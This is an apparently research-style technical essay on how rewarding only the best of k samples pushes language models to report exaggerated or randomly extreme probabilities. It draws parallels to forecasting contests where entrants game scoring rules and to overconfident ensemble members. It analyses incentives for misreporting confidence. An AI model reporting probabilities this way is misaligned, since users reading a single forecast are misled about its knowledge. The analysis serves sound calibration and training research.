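Let $F(x)$ be the share of reports at or below $x$. If the event happens, the best score belongs to the highest report, and the highest of $k$ reports is at or below $x$ with probability $F(x)^k$. As a report rises past $x$, its score in this case improves at rate $(1-x)w(x)$, where $w$ is the weight that distinguishes one proper rule from another. The group misses that improvement whenever its highest report stops short of $x$. If the event does not happen, the lowest report counts, and the group loses $x\,w(x)$ whenever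 all $k$ reports lie above $x$. Adding up the losses over all $x$ gives the expected shortfall from a perfect score:

$$\int_0^1 w(x)\,\Big[\,p(1-x)\,F(x)^k + (1-p)\,x\,(1-F(x))^k\,\Big]\,dx.$$

The bracket at each $x$ depends only on the value of $F$ there, so one can minimize it separately at every $x$. At the minimum a small change in $F(x)$ makes no difference, which requires

$$p(1-x)\,F(x)^{k-1} = (1-p)\,x\,(1-F(x))^{k-1}.$$

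Taking logarithms,

$$\operatorname{logit} F(x) = \frac{\operatorname{logit} x - \operatorname{logit} p}{k-1}.$$

This $F$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so it is a genuine distribution. To draw a report from it, pick a number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and solve $F(q) = U$:

$$\operatorname{logit} q = \operatorname{logit} p + (k-1)\operatorname{logit} U.$$

$\operatorname{logit} U$ follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell curve centered at zero with a standard deviation of about 1.8 and slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution. In log-odds, each report is the belief plus random noise that grows in proportion to $k-1$, so at $k = 1$ there is no noise and the report equals the belief.

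The weight $w$ no longer appears, so every smooth, strictly proper rule leads to the same distribution of reports. This includes the log score, despite its unlimited penalty for a confident miss, because such a miss doesn't lower the group's reward if another sample leaned the other way.

When $p = 0.5$ and $k = 2$, the formula reduces to $F(x) = x$, so reports spread evenly from 0 to 1. If both samples report 0.5, the better squared error is always 1/4. With evenly spread reports, the better squared error averages 1/6, but a single report's squared error averages 1/3. Under the log score, moving from 0.5 to evenly spread reports lowers the average penalty for the better of two from 0.69 to 0.50 and raises it for a single report from 0.69 to 1. If one sample is drawn from the even spread, adding a second sample with any report lowers the better squared error by 1/6 on average, so training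 under the Brier score does not push reports away from this mixture. For the same reason, the $k = 2$ credits in the table are almost equal, since the four reports of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are already close to an even spread.

Randomly reporting only 0s and 1s does worse than the best mixture. With $k = 2$, both reports are wrong a quarter of the time, so the lower squared error averages 1/4, the same as honest reporting. With $k = 4$, the lowest squared error averages 1/16, or 0.063, which is far below the honest 0.25, but the best mixture achieves about 0.046. The best mixture includes some moderate reports because they reduce the error when all the samples fall on the wrong side.

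The share of extreme reports rises quickly with $k$:

| $k$ | Belief 0.5: below 0.05 or above 0.95 | Belief 0.7: below 0.05 | Belief 0.7: above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 2% | 11% |
| 4 | 55% | 22% | 33% |
| 8 | 79% | 37% | 43% |

The extreme reports fall on both sides of the model's belief. At $k = 8$, a model whose belief in an event is 70% would report a probability below 5% in more than a third of its samples, and above 50% in only 53% of them. By contrast, with unrelated rivals, a convex value pushes each report further in the direction it already leans.

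$k$ need not be a whole number, so the noise can change in smaller steps. Nishimori and colleagues extended their objective to fractional numbers of samples and got their best results on a set of simplified Atari games with $k$ between 1.2 and 1.4. Such a mild preference for the best sample causes only mild scatter. For an event with a 50% chance, the formula with $k = 1.2$ puts 90% of reports between 0.36 and 0.64.

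The distortion disappears if every sample has to give the same report. The best of several identical scores is just that score, so under a proper scoring rule the model does best by reporting its belief. But language models normally sample their numbers, and as the example of the 0.70 group shows, honest reporting is not stable once reports can vary. If all the samples report the belief, moving one of them in either direction raises the group's expected best score.

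Coordination between attempts would make the problem worse. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policies whose later attempts can depend on earlier ones. Such a forecaster could report 0 first and 1 second. One of the two reports would always get a perfect score, whatever the forecaster believed, and the pair would contain no information about the event.

### The same mixing rule for plain choices

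The closest published result concerns choices between answers. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) study drawing $n$ samples and keeping the best when it is uncertain which of several reward functions applies. Suppose exactly one of two candidate answers is right, and the first is right with probability $\alpha$. Their formula implies that the best policy gives the first answer with log-odds of $\operatorname{logit}(\alpha)/(n-1)$.

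A forecast fits this description, with one reward function for when the event happens and another for when it does not. The derivation above gives the same rule, since the share of reports above one half has log-odds of $\operatorname{logit}(p)/(k-1)$. The forecasting result is that rule applied at every threshold $x$. Being above the threshold is worth $p(1-x)$, being below it is worth $(1-p)x$, and the model divides its samples between the two sides by this rule.

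Nishimori and colleagues illustrate the mixture with a choice between two arms of a slot machine, one of which pays 1 and the other nothing. The probability that the second arm is the one that pays is 0.75. With a single try, the best policy always picks the second arm and earns 0.75 on average. With two independent tries from the same policy, the best policy picks that arm 75% of the time, which raises the average of the higher payment to 0.81. With five tries, it picks that arm 57% of the time. When there are many tries, the policy gains little from favoring the likelier arm and more from making sure it tries the other at least once.

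Both papers present this randomness as an advantage. Nishimori and colleagues say it makes an agent explore, and GX-Chen and colleagues say it keeps a model's answers varied in a way that reflects what is uncertain. With two samples, the mix of yes and no answers matches the probability. But when the same objective is applied to stated probabilities, someone who reads a single forecast sees only one draw. If the model's belief is 0.5 and it reports 0.97, the report overstates how much the model knows.

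GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that a single known reward function always has a deterministic optimum, even when only the best of $n$ samples counts. This applies to a mathematics problem with a fixed answer, since no policy can do better than always giving the right answer. It does not rule out the mixture for a forecast, because the outcome differs among events that the model can't tell apart, and no single report is best for all of them.

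Some experimental evidence suggests that training can reach such mixtures. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small transformer to output integers under two opposing rewards. One favored integers with the same parity as the last number in the prompt, and the other favored integers with the opposite parity. The model learned nothing under ordinary policy gradient training because the two rewards cancelled on average. When trained on the best of several samples, it produced both kinds of output. Its success rate was about 50% with one sample and rose with more samples. However, the model had to choose between types of answer and was not asked to report a probability.

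A similar distortion occurs with continuous outcomes. In *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, Thiede and Brahma (2019) studied models that predict where road users will go, trained on a loss that counts only the closest of $N$ predictions. They prove that the predictions approximately follow the square root of the true probability density. If a pedestrian is nine times as likely to reach one spot as another, the models predict that spot only about three times as often. Because these models output positions, the flatter distribution makes their predictions too scattered. When the output is itself a probability, the same incentive to cover unlikely outcomes produces reports near 0 and 1.

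### When each sample rates its own answer

The result changes in the own-answer case. The reward that Damani and colleagues use, correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence, favors honesty when each sample is rewarded separately. What happens if a developer keeps that reward but trains on the best of $k$ samples?

Suppose first that every sample states the same confidence $q$. A correct answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$, which is never below 0, and a wrong answer earns $-q^2$, which is never above 0. A correct answer therefore wins whenever the group contains one. Let $P$ be the chance that at least one of the $k$ answers is right. The expected best reward is

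$$P\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-P)\,q^2 = 2Pq - q^2,$$

which is highest at $q = P$. If the answers are right independently, each with chance $p$, the best confidence to state is

$$q = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

The reported confidence that maximizes the expected reward is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is right. With $p = 0.3$ and $k = 8$, the model should report 94% confidence in answers that are right 30% of the time. High confidence in a wrong answer isn't penalized when another sample is right, because only the highest-scoring sample counts. It lowers the reward only when all eight samples are wrong, which happens 6% of the time.

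| Chance that one answer is right | Best common confidence, $k=2$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% |
| 30% | 51% | 76% | 94% |
| 60% | 84% | 97% | 99.9% |

If samples may state different confidences, the model can do better still. Assume that it can't tell which of its samples are right, so that the stated confidence carries no information about correctness within the group. Let $G(x)$ be the share of reports above $x$. When some answers are right, the most confident of them gives the best reward. When none is, the least confident one does. The same step-by-step accounting as before leads to a bracket that the best $G$ must minimize at each $x$:

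$$(1-x)\,(1-p\,G)^k + (1-p)^k\,x\,G^k.$$

At $G = 1$, where every report lies above $x$, the rate of change of this bracket has the same sign as $x - p$. For any $x$ below $p$, the bracket is therefore still falling when $G$ reaches 1, and the best policy puts every report above $x$. Since this holds for every $x$ below $p$, the best policy never reports less than $p$, the true chance of being right.

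Above $p$, the bracket has its minimum where

$$\frac{G}{1-p\,G} = \left(\frac{p\,(1-x)}{(1-p)^k\,x}\right)^{1/(k-1)}.$$

With $p = 0.3$, this gives a median confidence of 51% at $k = 2$, 86% at $k = 4$ and 99.5% at $k = 8$. The share of reports above 95% is 3%, 36% and 67%, respectively. Spreading the reports gives a moderate gain over a common number. At $k = 2$, the expected best reward is 0.216 for honest confidence, 0.260 for the best common number and 0.292 for the best spread of reports.

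So own-answer confidence can be too high but not too low. The honest report would be 30%, and no sample in a fully optimized group reports a lower number. This would make the miscalibration easier to detect than in the shared-outcome case. If all events have a chance of one half, reports in the shared-outcome case average 50%, so comparing the average report with the overall frequency would not expose the miscalibration. One has to check the extreme reports separately to see that events given 95% happen only half the time. With own-answer confidence, the average report is well above the share of correct answers, so comparing the two is enough.

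The best confidence to report depends largely on whether the sampled answers are right independently of one another. Suppose that a model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, and that this answer is right for 30% of the questions it can't tell apart. Eight samples are then no more likely to contain a right answer than one, and if every sample must report the same confidence, the best report is the honest figure of 30%. If the reports can vary, the best ones again include both extremes, because all the samples are right or wrong together.

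Real models fall in between. After Walder and Karkhanis trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics with $k = 8$, a single sample solved 20.7% of test problems, and at least one of eight samples solved 42.6%. If all eight samples answered independently with the same 20.7% chance on every problem, the second figure would be 84%. It is lower because the model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. If such a model could not tell easy problems from hard ones and had to state one probability for all of them, the best-of-eight reward would favor 43%, about twice its single-sample success rate. More varied answers would widen this gap because they raise the chance that at least one is right.

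### How close training would come to these optima

Both optima describe a model that has finished learning and can report any probability. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which would leave the reports between their initial distribution and the optimum. However, Damani and colleagues trained their models to state confidence without this penalty.

Training may also stop short of the optimum on its own when $k$ is large. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate how sharply their objective curves around its optimum, which indicates how strongly training corrects a mixture that is slightly off. For two equally likely answers, their formula gives a curvature of 2 with two samples, 3 with four, 0.9 with eight and 0.015 with sixteen. The correction is weak with sixteen samples because even a model that splits its answers 70 to 30 would produce both answers 99.7% of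 the time, so moving to the optimal even split would gain almost nothing.

The exact shares of extreme reports predicted at large $k$ are therefore less reliable than those at $k = 2$ or 4. The initial incentive to stop reporting honestly does not fade in the same way. When every rival reports 0.70, reporting 0 adds 0.147 to the expected best score whether there is one rival or fifteen.

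## Evidence from contests and from training that keeps only the best prediction

Forecasting contests have long given people much the same incentive. Most add up each entrant's scores and award a prize only to the highest total. If rewarding only the best score encourages exaggeration, we should expect that entrants who want the prize will exaggerate and that winning entries will often be more extreme than the evidence justified.

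### What a prize for winning does to an honest forecaster

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modeled two forecasters who each report a probability for a single event. Each receives a payment from a proper scoring rule and a bonus for outscoring the other, and a parameter sets how much the bonus matters. Lichtendahl and Winkler worked out the best reply to an honest rival and the equilibrium when both forecasters want to win. They concluded that a competitive forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe.

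A simple case gives an idea of the sizes involved. Let the Brier score have weight $1-b$ and winning have weight $b$. Suppose that the rival is honest and calibrated, that its reports are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the two forecasters' information is independent once the outcome is fixed. A calibrated rival reports high numbers more often when the event happens, so a report of $q$ beats it with probability $q^2$ if the event happens and $(1-q)^2$ if it does not. A forecaster with belief $p$ then maximizes

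$$-(1-b)(q-p)^2 + b\,\big[\,p\,q^2 + (1-p)(1-q)^2\,\big],$$

up to a constant, and the best report satisfies

$$q - \tfrac12 = \frac{p-\tfrac12}{1-2b}$$

until it reaches 0 or 1. With a belief of 0.70, the best report is 0.75 when $b = 0.1$, 0.83 when $b = 0.2$ and 1 when $b = 0.3$.

A reader who knew $b$ could reverse the formula and recover the belief, except where several beliefs lead to the same report. For example, with $b = 0.2$, every belief of 0.8 or more becomes a report of 1. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out more generally that a decision maker can adjust for exaggeration. They add that competitive forecasters can look overconfident even when their private beliefs are well calibrated, so poorly calibrated reports don't establish that the beliefs are wrong.

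When only the winner is rewarded, a forecaster can greatly raise her chance of winning by slightly misreporting her belief. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, the first of whom believes an event has an 80% chance and the second 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so by her own estimate she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 91% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises that chance to 80% and lowers her expected Brier score by only 0.012. Adding questions doesn't necessarily remove this incentive, because in a more general version of the example every entrant reports 50% on all questions but one, and that question decides the winner.

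Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no contest that chooses its winner deterministically can guarantee that an honest report is strictly better than every other report. A contest on a fixed list of yes-or-no questions has finitely many outcomes, but an entrant can choose among infinitely many reports. At least two different reports must therefore win in exactly the same cases, and an entrant who believes one of them is just as likely to win by submitting the other.

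Forecasters who know little may exaggerate the most. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) work out what two forecasters would report in a contest on a single event. One knows the event's true chance, and the other has no information and believes it is 50%. If the true chance is 30%, the informed forecaster reports 0, and the uninformed one reports 0 or 1 at random. Neither reports the probability they believe, and the uninformed forecaster wins 40% of the time.

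More rivals make the problem worse. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes experts whose honest predictions of a quantity are close together, while the outcome usually falls well above or below all of them. If ten equally good experts are honest, each wins a tenth of the time. An expert who moves just beyond the others on one side wins nearly half the time, because the outermost prediction is the closest to almost every outcome on that side. Similarly, if all the samples in a rollout group report an honest 0.70, one sample could win more often by reporting a slightly higher probability.

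Exaggeration can benefit people who average the forecasts. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) analyzes a contest with a prize for the closest point forecast, in which each entrant has some shared information and some private information. Entrants exaggerate their private information, which makes the average of their forecasts more accurate than an average of honest forecasts, because the honest average gives the shared information too much weight. A rollout group has less room for this benefit because one model produces all the samples from the same prompt, so each sample contains little information that the others lack.

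### Extreme forecasts can win by luck

Selecting the winner favors risky forecasts even if nobody is trying to exploit the rules. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a contest with 300 entrants and 100 questions whose true chances ranged from 5% to 95%. Each entrant's reports were off by a fixed amount, too high or too low at random. This amount rose evenly from 0 for the best entrant to 0.3 for the worst.

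The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate entrants never won. An entrant in 100th place has an error of 0.1 and would lose to a perfect forecaster about 87% of the time in a direct comparison. But the best forecasters all submit almost the same reports and get almost the same score, so having many of them barely raises the chance that one of them wins. Entrants with moderate errors submit reports that differ widely from one another, and some happen to err toward the actual outcomes on most questions.

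Aldous explains this with 100 questions that each have a true chance of one half. A perfect forecaster reports 0.5 every time and has a total squared error of exactly 25. An entrant who randomly reports 0.4 or 0.6 has an expected total of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, so their chance of beating the perfect forecaster is around 15%. An entrant who randomly reports 0.3 or 0.7 has an expected total of 29 and less than a 2% chance. But if 100 entrants do this, the chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster is about 83%.

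The size of the effect depends on the entrants' errors. When Aldous raised everyone's errors, so that even the best entrant was off by 0.1 or 0.15, more accurate entrants became more likely to win, though the winner was still less likely to be one of the very best than intuition suggests. He also warns that real entrants read the same evidence and tend to err in the same direction, whereas his simulated entrants err independently. Training samples resemble the simulated entrants in that a language model's reports vary at random, and selection can favor the extreme ones even if the model has no strategy.

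In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang examined the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters and found that those who were better at calling extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. Someone who often makes extreme predictions will get some extreme outcomes right and many ordinary ones wrong. The survey collects point forecasts of economic quantities, so it provides evidence about judging forecasters by their best calls, but not about the calibration of probabilities.

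### March Machine Learning Mania

The best-documented field evidence comes from an annual contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Entrants give a win probability for every possible pairing in the US college basketball tournament, and Kaggle scores the games that are played. The early contests scored 63 games by average log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed. Kaggle let each entrant submit two sets of predictions and ranked the entrant by the better one.

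Some teams used the two entries to back both sides of the final. Lopez and a colleague won the contest in 2014, and in *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament* he describes how they submit the same model twice and change only the predictions for the final. One entry gives every possible finalist from the left half of the bracket a probability of 1 of winning the final, and the other does the same for the right half, so one of the two is certain to predict the final perfectly. Using simulations of the 2014 tournament, Lopez estimated that this roughly doubled their chance of winning the contest.

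Predicting the final correctly with certainty, instead of reporting 50%, improves the average log loss by 0.69/63, or 0.011. That is a large gain in a close contest. In 2014 the winning score was 0.530, and 0.541 would have taken fourth place. Contestants who submit two entries with opposite predictions for the final act like the coordinated forecaster that reports 0 on its first attempt and 1 on its second. Their entries are unusually clear evidence of misreporting, because nobody can believe both.

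Teams also gamble on upsets. Lopez estimated that giving a single first-round upset a probability of 1 would have raised his team's chance of winning in 2014 from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15. He and his colleague chose not to, but he says several recent top-five teams did. One of them, BAYZ, finished third in 2016 and among the bottom 15 in each of the next two contests.

In 2014, one entrant took the idea further and broke the rules by submitting many copies of one entry under different names, each with a different upset. The copy that correctly had Mercer beating Duke finished ahead of Lopez's team until Kaggle disqualified it. An entrant who gave Mercer a 5% chance would have had a log loss of about 3 on that game, which adds 0.048 to the average over 63 games. That is almost as large as the gap between the median score (0.489) and the winning score (0.439) in the following year's contest,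 according to slides by Arfa (2015), who finished 79th of 341 teams. Arfa advised gambling more by adjusting a few games by hand, which he says most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had done.

The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organization Battelle, modeled the other entrants as well as the games. Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket* puts the field at more than 440 competitors. The blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017) reproduces part of his interview with Kaggle. Landgraf simulated the tournament and his rivals' entries 10,000 times, then looked for the pair of entries that most often finished in the prize-winning top five. He estimated that his best honest probabilities had a 15% chance of winning a prize and the optimized pair 25%.

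Part of that gain may come from having a second entry rather than from misreporting. Landgraf drew the candidate pairs at random from his model's range of plausible probabilities, so his entries may have been scattered around his best estimates without being consistently more extreme. That scatter would be closer to the random mixtures that max@k rewards than to the steady exaggeration of Lichtendahl and Winkler's forecasters. Like Lopez's figures, Landgraf's percentages are estimates from an entrant's own simulation, and they would change if he assumed a different set of rivals.

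The contest has since grown, with 3,485 entries in 2026 according to LaRock's *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* (2026). Qrytics' *Kaggle Competition*, an unofficial guide, lists the Brier score as the measure for that year. The Brier penalty for a game is at most one point, even for a wrong forecast of 1, so a failed gamble does less damage than under the log score. But an honest entry has less chance of finishing first in a larger field.

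### Why scoring many questions together helps

Aldous says that honesty is best in the long run. Monroe and colleagues call a version of this view folklore and test it for the usual contest, in which the highest total Brier score wins. They find one case where the view fails no matter how many questions the contest has, and another where it approximately holds.

In the first case, one forecaster knows which outcome of each event has a 90% chance, while all its rivals believe and report 50%. If the informed forecaster reports 90%, it wins when the more likely outcome occurs on more than 70% of the questions. If it reports 70%, it wins when that happens on more than 60% of them. The more moderate report wins whenever the honest one does, and in some other cases too, so honesty is never the best strategy, however long the contest.

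In this example, the forecaster gains by hedging toward one half, which is the opposite of exaggerating. With 32 questions, the honest forecaster already wins about 99.9% of the time, so moving to 70% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to its chance of winning. The example disproves the general claim that honesty is best in a long contest, but a real forecaster would have little reason to hedge this way.

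In the second case, two forecasters are competing and each is unsure who will win. Monroe and colleagues prove that a forecaster will then report close to its belief on every question, under conditions that amount to the following:

- The difference between the two scores on each question is uncertain enough, with a smooth distribution.
- The standard deviation of the difference between the two totals is above 4.
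- The forecaster thinks its chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%, whatever it reports.

The bound on the gap between report and belief then shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/4}$, where $m$ is the number of questions, so halving it takes sixteen times as many questions. The condition on the standard deviation also requires many questions. If two forecasters' reports differ by 0.2 on events with a 70% chance, the difference between their scores has a variance of about 0.034 per question, so the standard deviation of the total difference passes 4 only after about 480 questions. In a contest that long, even a modest difference in skill can make one forecaster the clear favorite, which violates the last condition.

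One approximation explains both cases. Consider two forecasters, and suppose that the first one's lead on all the other questions is roughly normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. On the remaining question, the rival reports $r$. After dropping terms that vanish in a long contest, the first forecaster's best report satisfies

$$\operatorname{logit} q \approx \operatorname{logit} p - \frac{2\mu}{\tau^2}\,(q-r).$$

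A forecaster who expects to be level with the rival reports honestly, because one more point is then worth nearly the same whether the score on this question is good or bad. One who expects to be ahead moves toward the rival's report to protect the lead, and one who expects to be behind moves away from it, which means exaggerating if the rival's report is more moderate.

If one forecaster is better by a fixed amount per question, $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ both grow in proportion to the number of questions, and the distortion does not fade as questions are added. In a large field of equally good forecasters, each has to finish some number of standard deviations above its expected result to win, so the distortion fades with the square root of the number of questions. Suppose winning takes two standard deviations, with the same variance of 0.034 per question. If the rival to beat reports 0.5, the best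 report for a belief of 0.70 is about 0.83 with 100 questions and 0.73 with 1,000.

Monroe and colleagues prove their favorable result only for two forecasters, and they expect the bound to loosen quickly as the number of forecasters grows. With many competitors, even a very good forecaster has to beat the best of many scores and so has a reason to exaggerate, which fits the accounts from Kaggle. Srinivasan and colleagues also read the result as applying only when few competitors are skilled.

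Max@k training on single questions gets no such protection. A training run may cover thousands of questions, but it picks the best sample separately on each one and then adds up the winning scores. A contest adds up each forecaster's scores first and then picks the best total. Writing $q_{it}$ for sample $i$'s report on question $t$, the two objectives are

$$\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i S(q_{it},y_t)\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \sum_{t} S(q_{it},y_t)\Big].$$

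Under the first objective, a good result on one question can't make up for a bad one on another, and a sample that does badly on one question can still supply the winning score on the next, whereas under the second, each sample is scored on all its reports together. Suppose every event has a true chance of one half, and each sample randomly reports a probability a fixed distance above or below 0.5. The table shows the pair of reports that gives the best expected result under the Brier score.

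| Questions added up before choosing the best | Two samples | Eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.004 or 0.996 |
| 100 | 0.47 or 0.53 | 0.43 or 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.497 or 0.503 | 0.493 or 0.507 |

The first row stays the same however many questions the model trains on.

### Ensembles trained on their best member

Machine learning has its own history of rewarding only the best prediction. In 2012, Abner Guzman-Rivera, Dhruv Batra and Pushmeet Kohli introduced multiple choice learning, which trains an ensemble, a set of models that work on the same task. Each training example counts only toward the member that handles it best. For members $f_1,\dots,f_M$ and a loss $\ell$, for which lower is better, the ensemble minimizes

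$$\sum_i \min_m \,\ell\big(f_m(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Stefan Lee, Senthil Purushwalkam and colleagues applied the method to deep networks in *Why M Heads Are Better than One* (2015). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, individual members classified 19% to 27% of the images correctly, but for more than 93% of the images at least one member was right. A network that recognized two of the ten classes perfectly and no others would be right 20% of the time, so we would expect these accuracies if different members had specialized in different classes.

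These specialists were also overconfident. If a network is trained only on ships and trucks because another network predicts cats better, it is never corrected for calling a cat a truck with near certainty. A user who doesn't know which network to trust might average their probabilities or pick the most confident one, and both methods fail if the wrong networks are as sure as the right one. *Confident Multiple Choice Learning* (2017), by Kimin Lee, Changho Hwang and colleagues, added a term to the loss that pushes networks toward equal probabilities for all classes on examples that another network predicts best. Later versions estimated the reliability of predictions separately. Resilient multiple choice learning, which Victor Letzelter and colleagues introduced in 2023, also trains a score for each prediction that estimates how likely it is to be the best one.

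Ensembles are only a partial guide to language models, because an ensemble's members have separate parameters and can each learn a fixed role. Given an image that is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, one member can always answer "cat" with full confidence and another "dog". Independent samples from one language model can't be given fixed roles, so they can differ only at random. The CIFAR-10 results still confirm that training on the best prediction can produce confident members that are usually wrong, even while the ensemble's best-member accuracy looks excellent.

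### Fine-tuning on forecasts chosen after the outcome

Developers can reward the best forecast without using max@k at all. They can have a model produce several forecasts for questions that have already resolved, keep the one that scored best, and fine-tune the model to imitate it. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, and the model's samples for each are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The procedure keeps 0.8 when the event happens, in 70% of cases, and 0.6 in the other 30%, with an average of

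$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.74.$$

As before, the honest forecast of 0.7 never wins, and the average of the kept forecasts is too high.

The forecasts kept for training will nevertheless look very accurate. Their average squared error is 0.136, compared with 0.21 for an honest forecaster who can't tell these events apart. The error is low because the forecasts were chosen after the outcomes were known, and the model can't do that for a new question. If it learns to report 0.8 in 70% of cases and 0.6 in the rest, its reports on new questions will be unrelated to the outcomes, and its squared error will be 0.22.

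If $H$ and $L$ are the highest and lowest reports in the group, the kept forecasts average $pH + (1-p)L$. Repeating the procedure makes the reports more extreme. Suppose each new round of samples extends 0.1 further in both directions, up to the limits of 0 and 1. The average of the kept forecasts rises from 0.74 to 0.78 and then 0.82. Once the top report reaches 1, the average falls as the bottom report continues to drop. It returns to 0.70 when the model reports 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the others, so here too the average alone can hide the miscalibration.

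In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang and colleagues generated forecasts and reasoning for resolved questions from forecasting platforms and kept those with a better Brier score than the crowd's forecast. Beating the crowd depends on the outcome, just as beating other samples does. If the crowd says 70%, a forecast of 99% is kept whenever the event happens.

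Halawi and colleagues recognized that this could make the fine-tuned model overconfident. To limit it, they discarded any forecast more than 0.15 away from the crowd's and averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's before training on it. These steps show that they expected exaggeration, but not how much would have occurred without them. In the example above, with a crowd forecast of 0.70, the training targets become 0.75 and 0.65 instead of 0.8 and 0.6. Their average, weighted by how often each is kept, is 0.72, so averaging with the crowd halves the exaggeration. Discarding distant forecasts limits how far any training target can lie from the crowd's forecast.

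## The case that pass@k training reduces overconfidence

In most training that rewards the best of several samples, the model never states a probability. It answers a math or programming problem several times, a checker marks each answer right or wrong, and the objective is pass@k. Some researchers say this kind of training protects against overconfidence, which seems to contradict the argument that rewarding the best sample pushes reported probabilities toward 0 and 1.

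### Why training eases off when a model already succeeds

Let $p$ be the chance that a single answer to a problem is right. Pass@k is then $1-(1-p)^k$, which climbs steeply while $p$ is small and levels off as $p$ grows. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

The last factor is the ordinary policy gradient, so for any one problem, pass@k training moves the model in the same direction as ordinary training, and only the size of the gradient differs. With $k = 10$, the gradient is about 9 times its ordinary size when $p = 0.01$, but only 0.02 times its ordinary size when $p = 0.5$. The two gradients are equal when $p$ is about 0.23.

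The credit that Walder and Karkhanis assign to each sample fades in the same way. When rewards are 0 or 1, a correct answer gets credit only from subsets that contain no other correct answer. In a group of 16 samples, each correct answer gets the following credit:

| Correct answers among 16 | Credit for each, $k=1$ | Credit for each, $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.267 |
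| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.062 |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 0.0006 |
| 10 or more | 0.0625 | 0 |

With ten correct answers, every subset of eight contains at least two of them. Removing one never lowers the subset's best reward, so the group provides no training signal.

Zhang and colleagues explain the fading weight as a tradeoff between responses. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so making one likelier makes others less likely. A model that is right half the time already succeeds at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time. Making its correct response likelier adds almost nothing to that figure and takes probability away from other approaches that might have been more useful.

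Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, apply the same idea to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from correct answers that someone else supplies. Ordinary fine-tuning maximizes the logarithm of $p$ and keeps pushing until $p$ reaches 1. Maximizing the logarithm of pass@k instead multiplies the usual gradient by

$$\frac{k\,p\,(1-p)^{k-1}}{1-(1-p)^k}.$$

This factor never exceeds 1 and is close to 1 when $p$ is tiny. For $k = 64$, it is 0.72 at $p = 0.01$, 0.13 at $p = 0.05$ and 0.008 at $p = 0.10$, so training nearly stops once the model gives the right answer one time in ten. Ousherovitch and Tewari call the objective a natural regularizer that prevents overconfidence. They credit this version to Feng Chen and colleagues, who introduced it as direct coverage optimization in a 2025 paper subtitled "Limiting confidence improves mathematical reasoning".

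In this work on pass@k, a model is overconfident when $p$, its probability of giving the correct answer, is so high that raising it further no longer helps pass@k. This differs from the usual meaning, in which a forecaster is overconfident if the events it calls 90% likely happen less than 90% of the time. A model that answers an easy problem correctly 99% of the time isn't overconfident in the usual sense, because its 99% probability matches how often it is right.

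Pass@k training could still plausibly improve calibration. A model that has learned to be nearly certain of every training answer may be just as certain on new problems, including those it gets wrong. Weakening the push toward certainty earlier could prevent this. Testing this would require comparing the model's certainty with its accuracy on new problems.

### When the model can't tell which answer is right

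If the model can work out the answer, pass@k training and ordinary training have the same optimum, which is to give the right answer every time. The weight $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ shrinks as the success rate $p$ rises, but it never turns negative. Any remaining variety arises because training stops before the optimum, or because the model can't improve on one problem without getting worse at another.

The optimum changes when the model can't tell which answer is right. Suppose exactly one of two candidate answers is correct, and the first is correct for 70% of the problems the model can't tell apart. Ordinary training favors giving the first answer every time. If we measure confidence by the share of samples that give the most common answer, as Nakkiran and colleagues do, the model is 100% confident but right only 70% of the time.

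According to the mixing rule of GX-Chen and colleagues, the best policy under pass@k divides the log-odds of the first answer by $k-1$. With $k = 2$, the model gives the first answer in 70% of its samples, and its confidence matches its accuracy. With $k = 8$, the share falls to 53%, which makes the model underconfident by 17 points. So pass@k training can correct this kind of overconfidence when $k$ is small, but it overcorrects when $k$ is large.

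The exact match at $k = 2$ holds only when there are two candidate answers. If three answers have chances of 60%, 30% and 10% of being correct, the best pass@2 policy gives the first in two thirds of its samples and the second in one third, and it never gives the third.

### Evidence on variety and its cost

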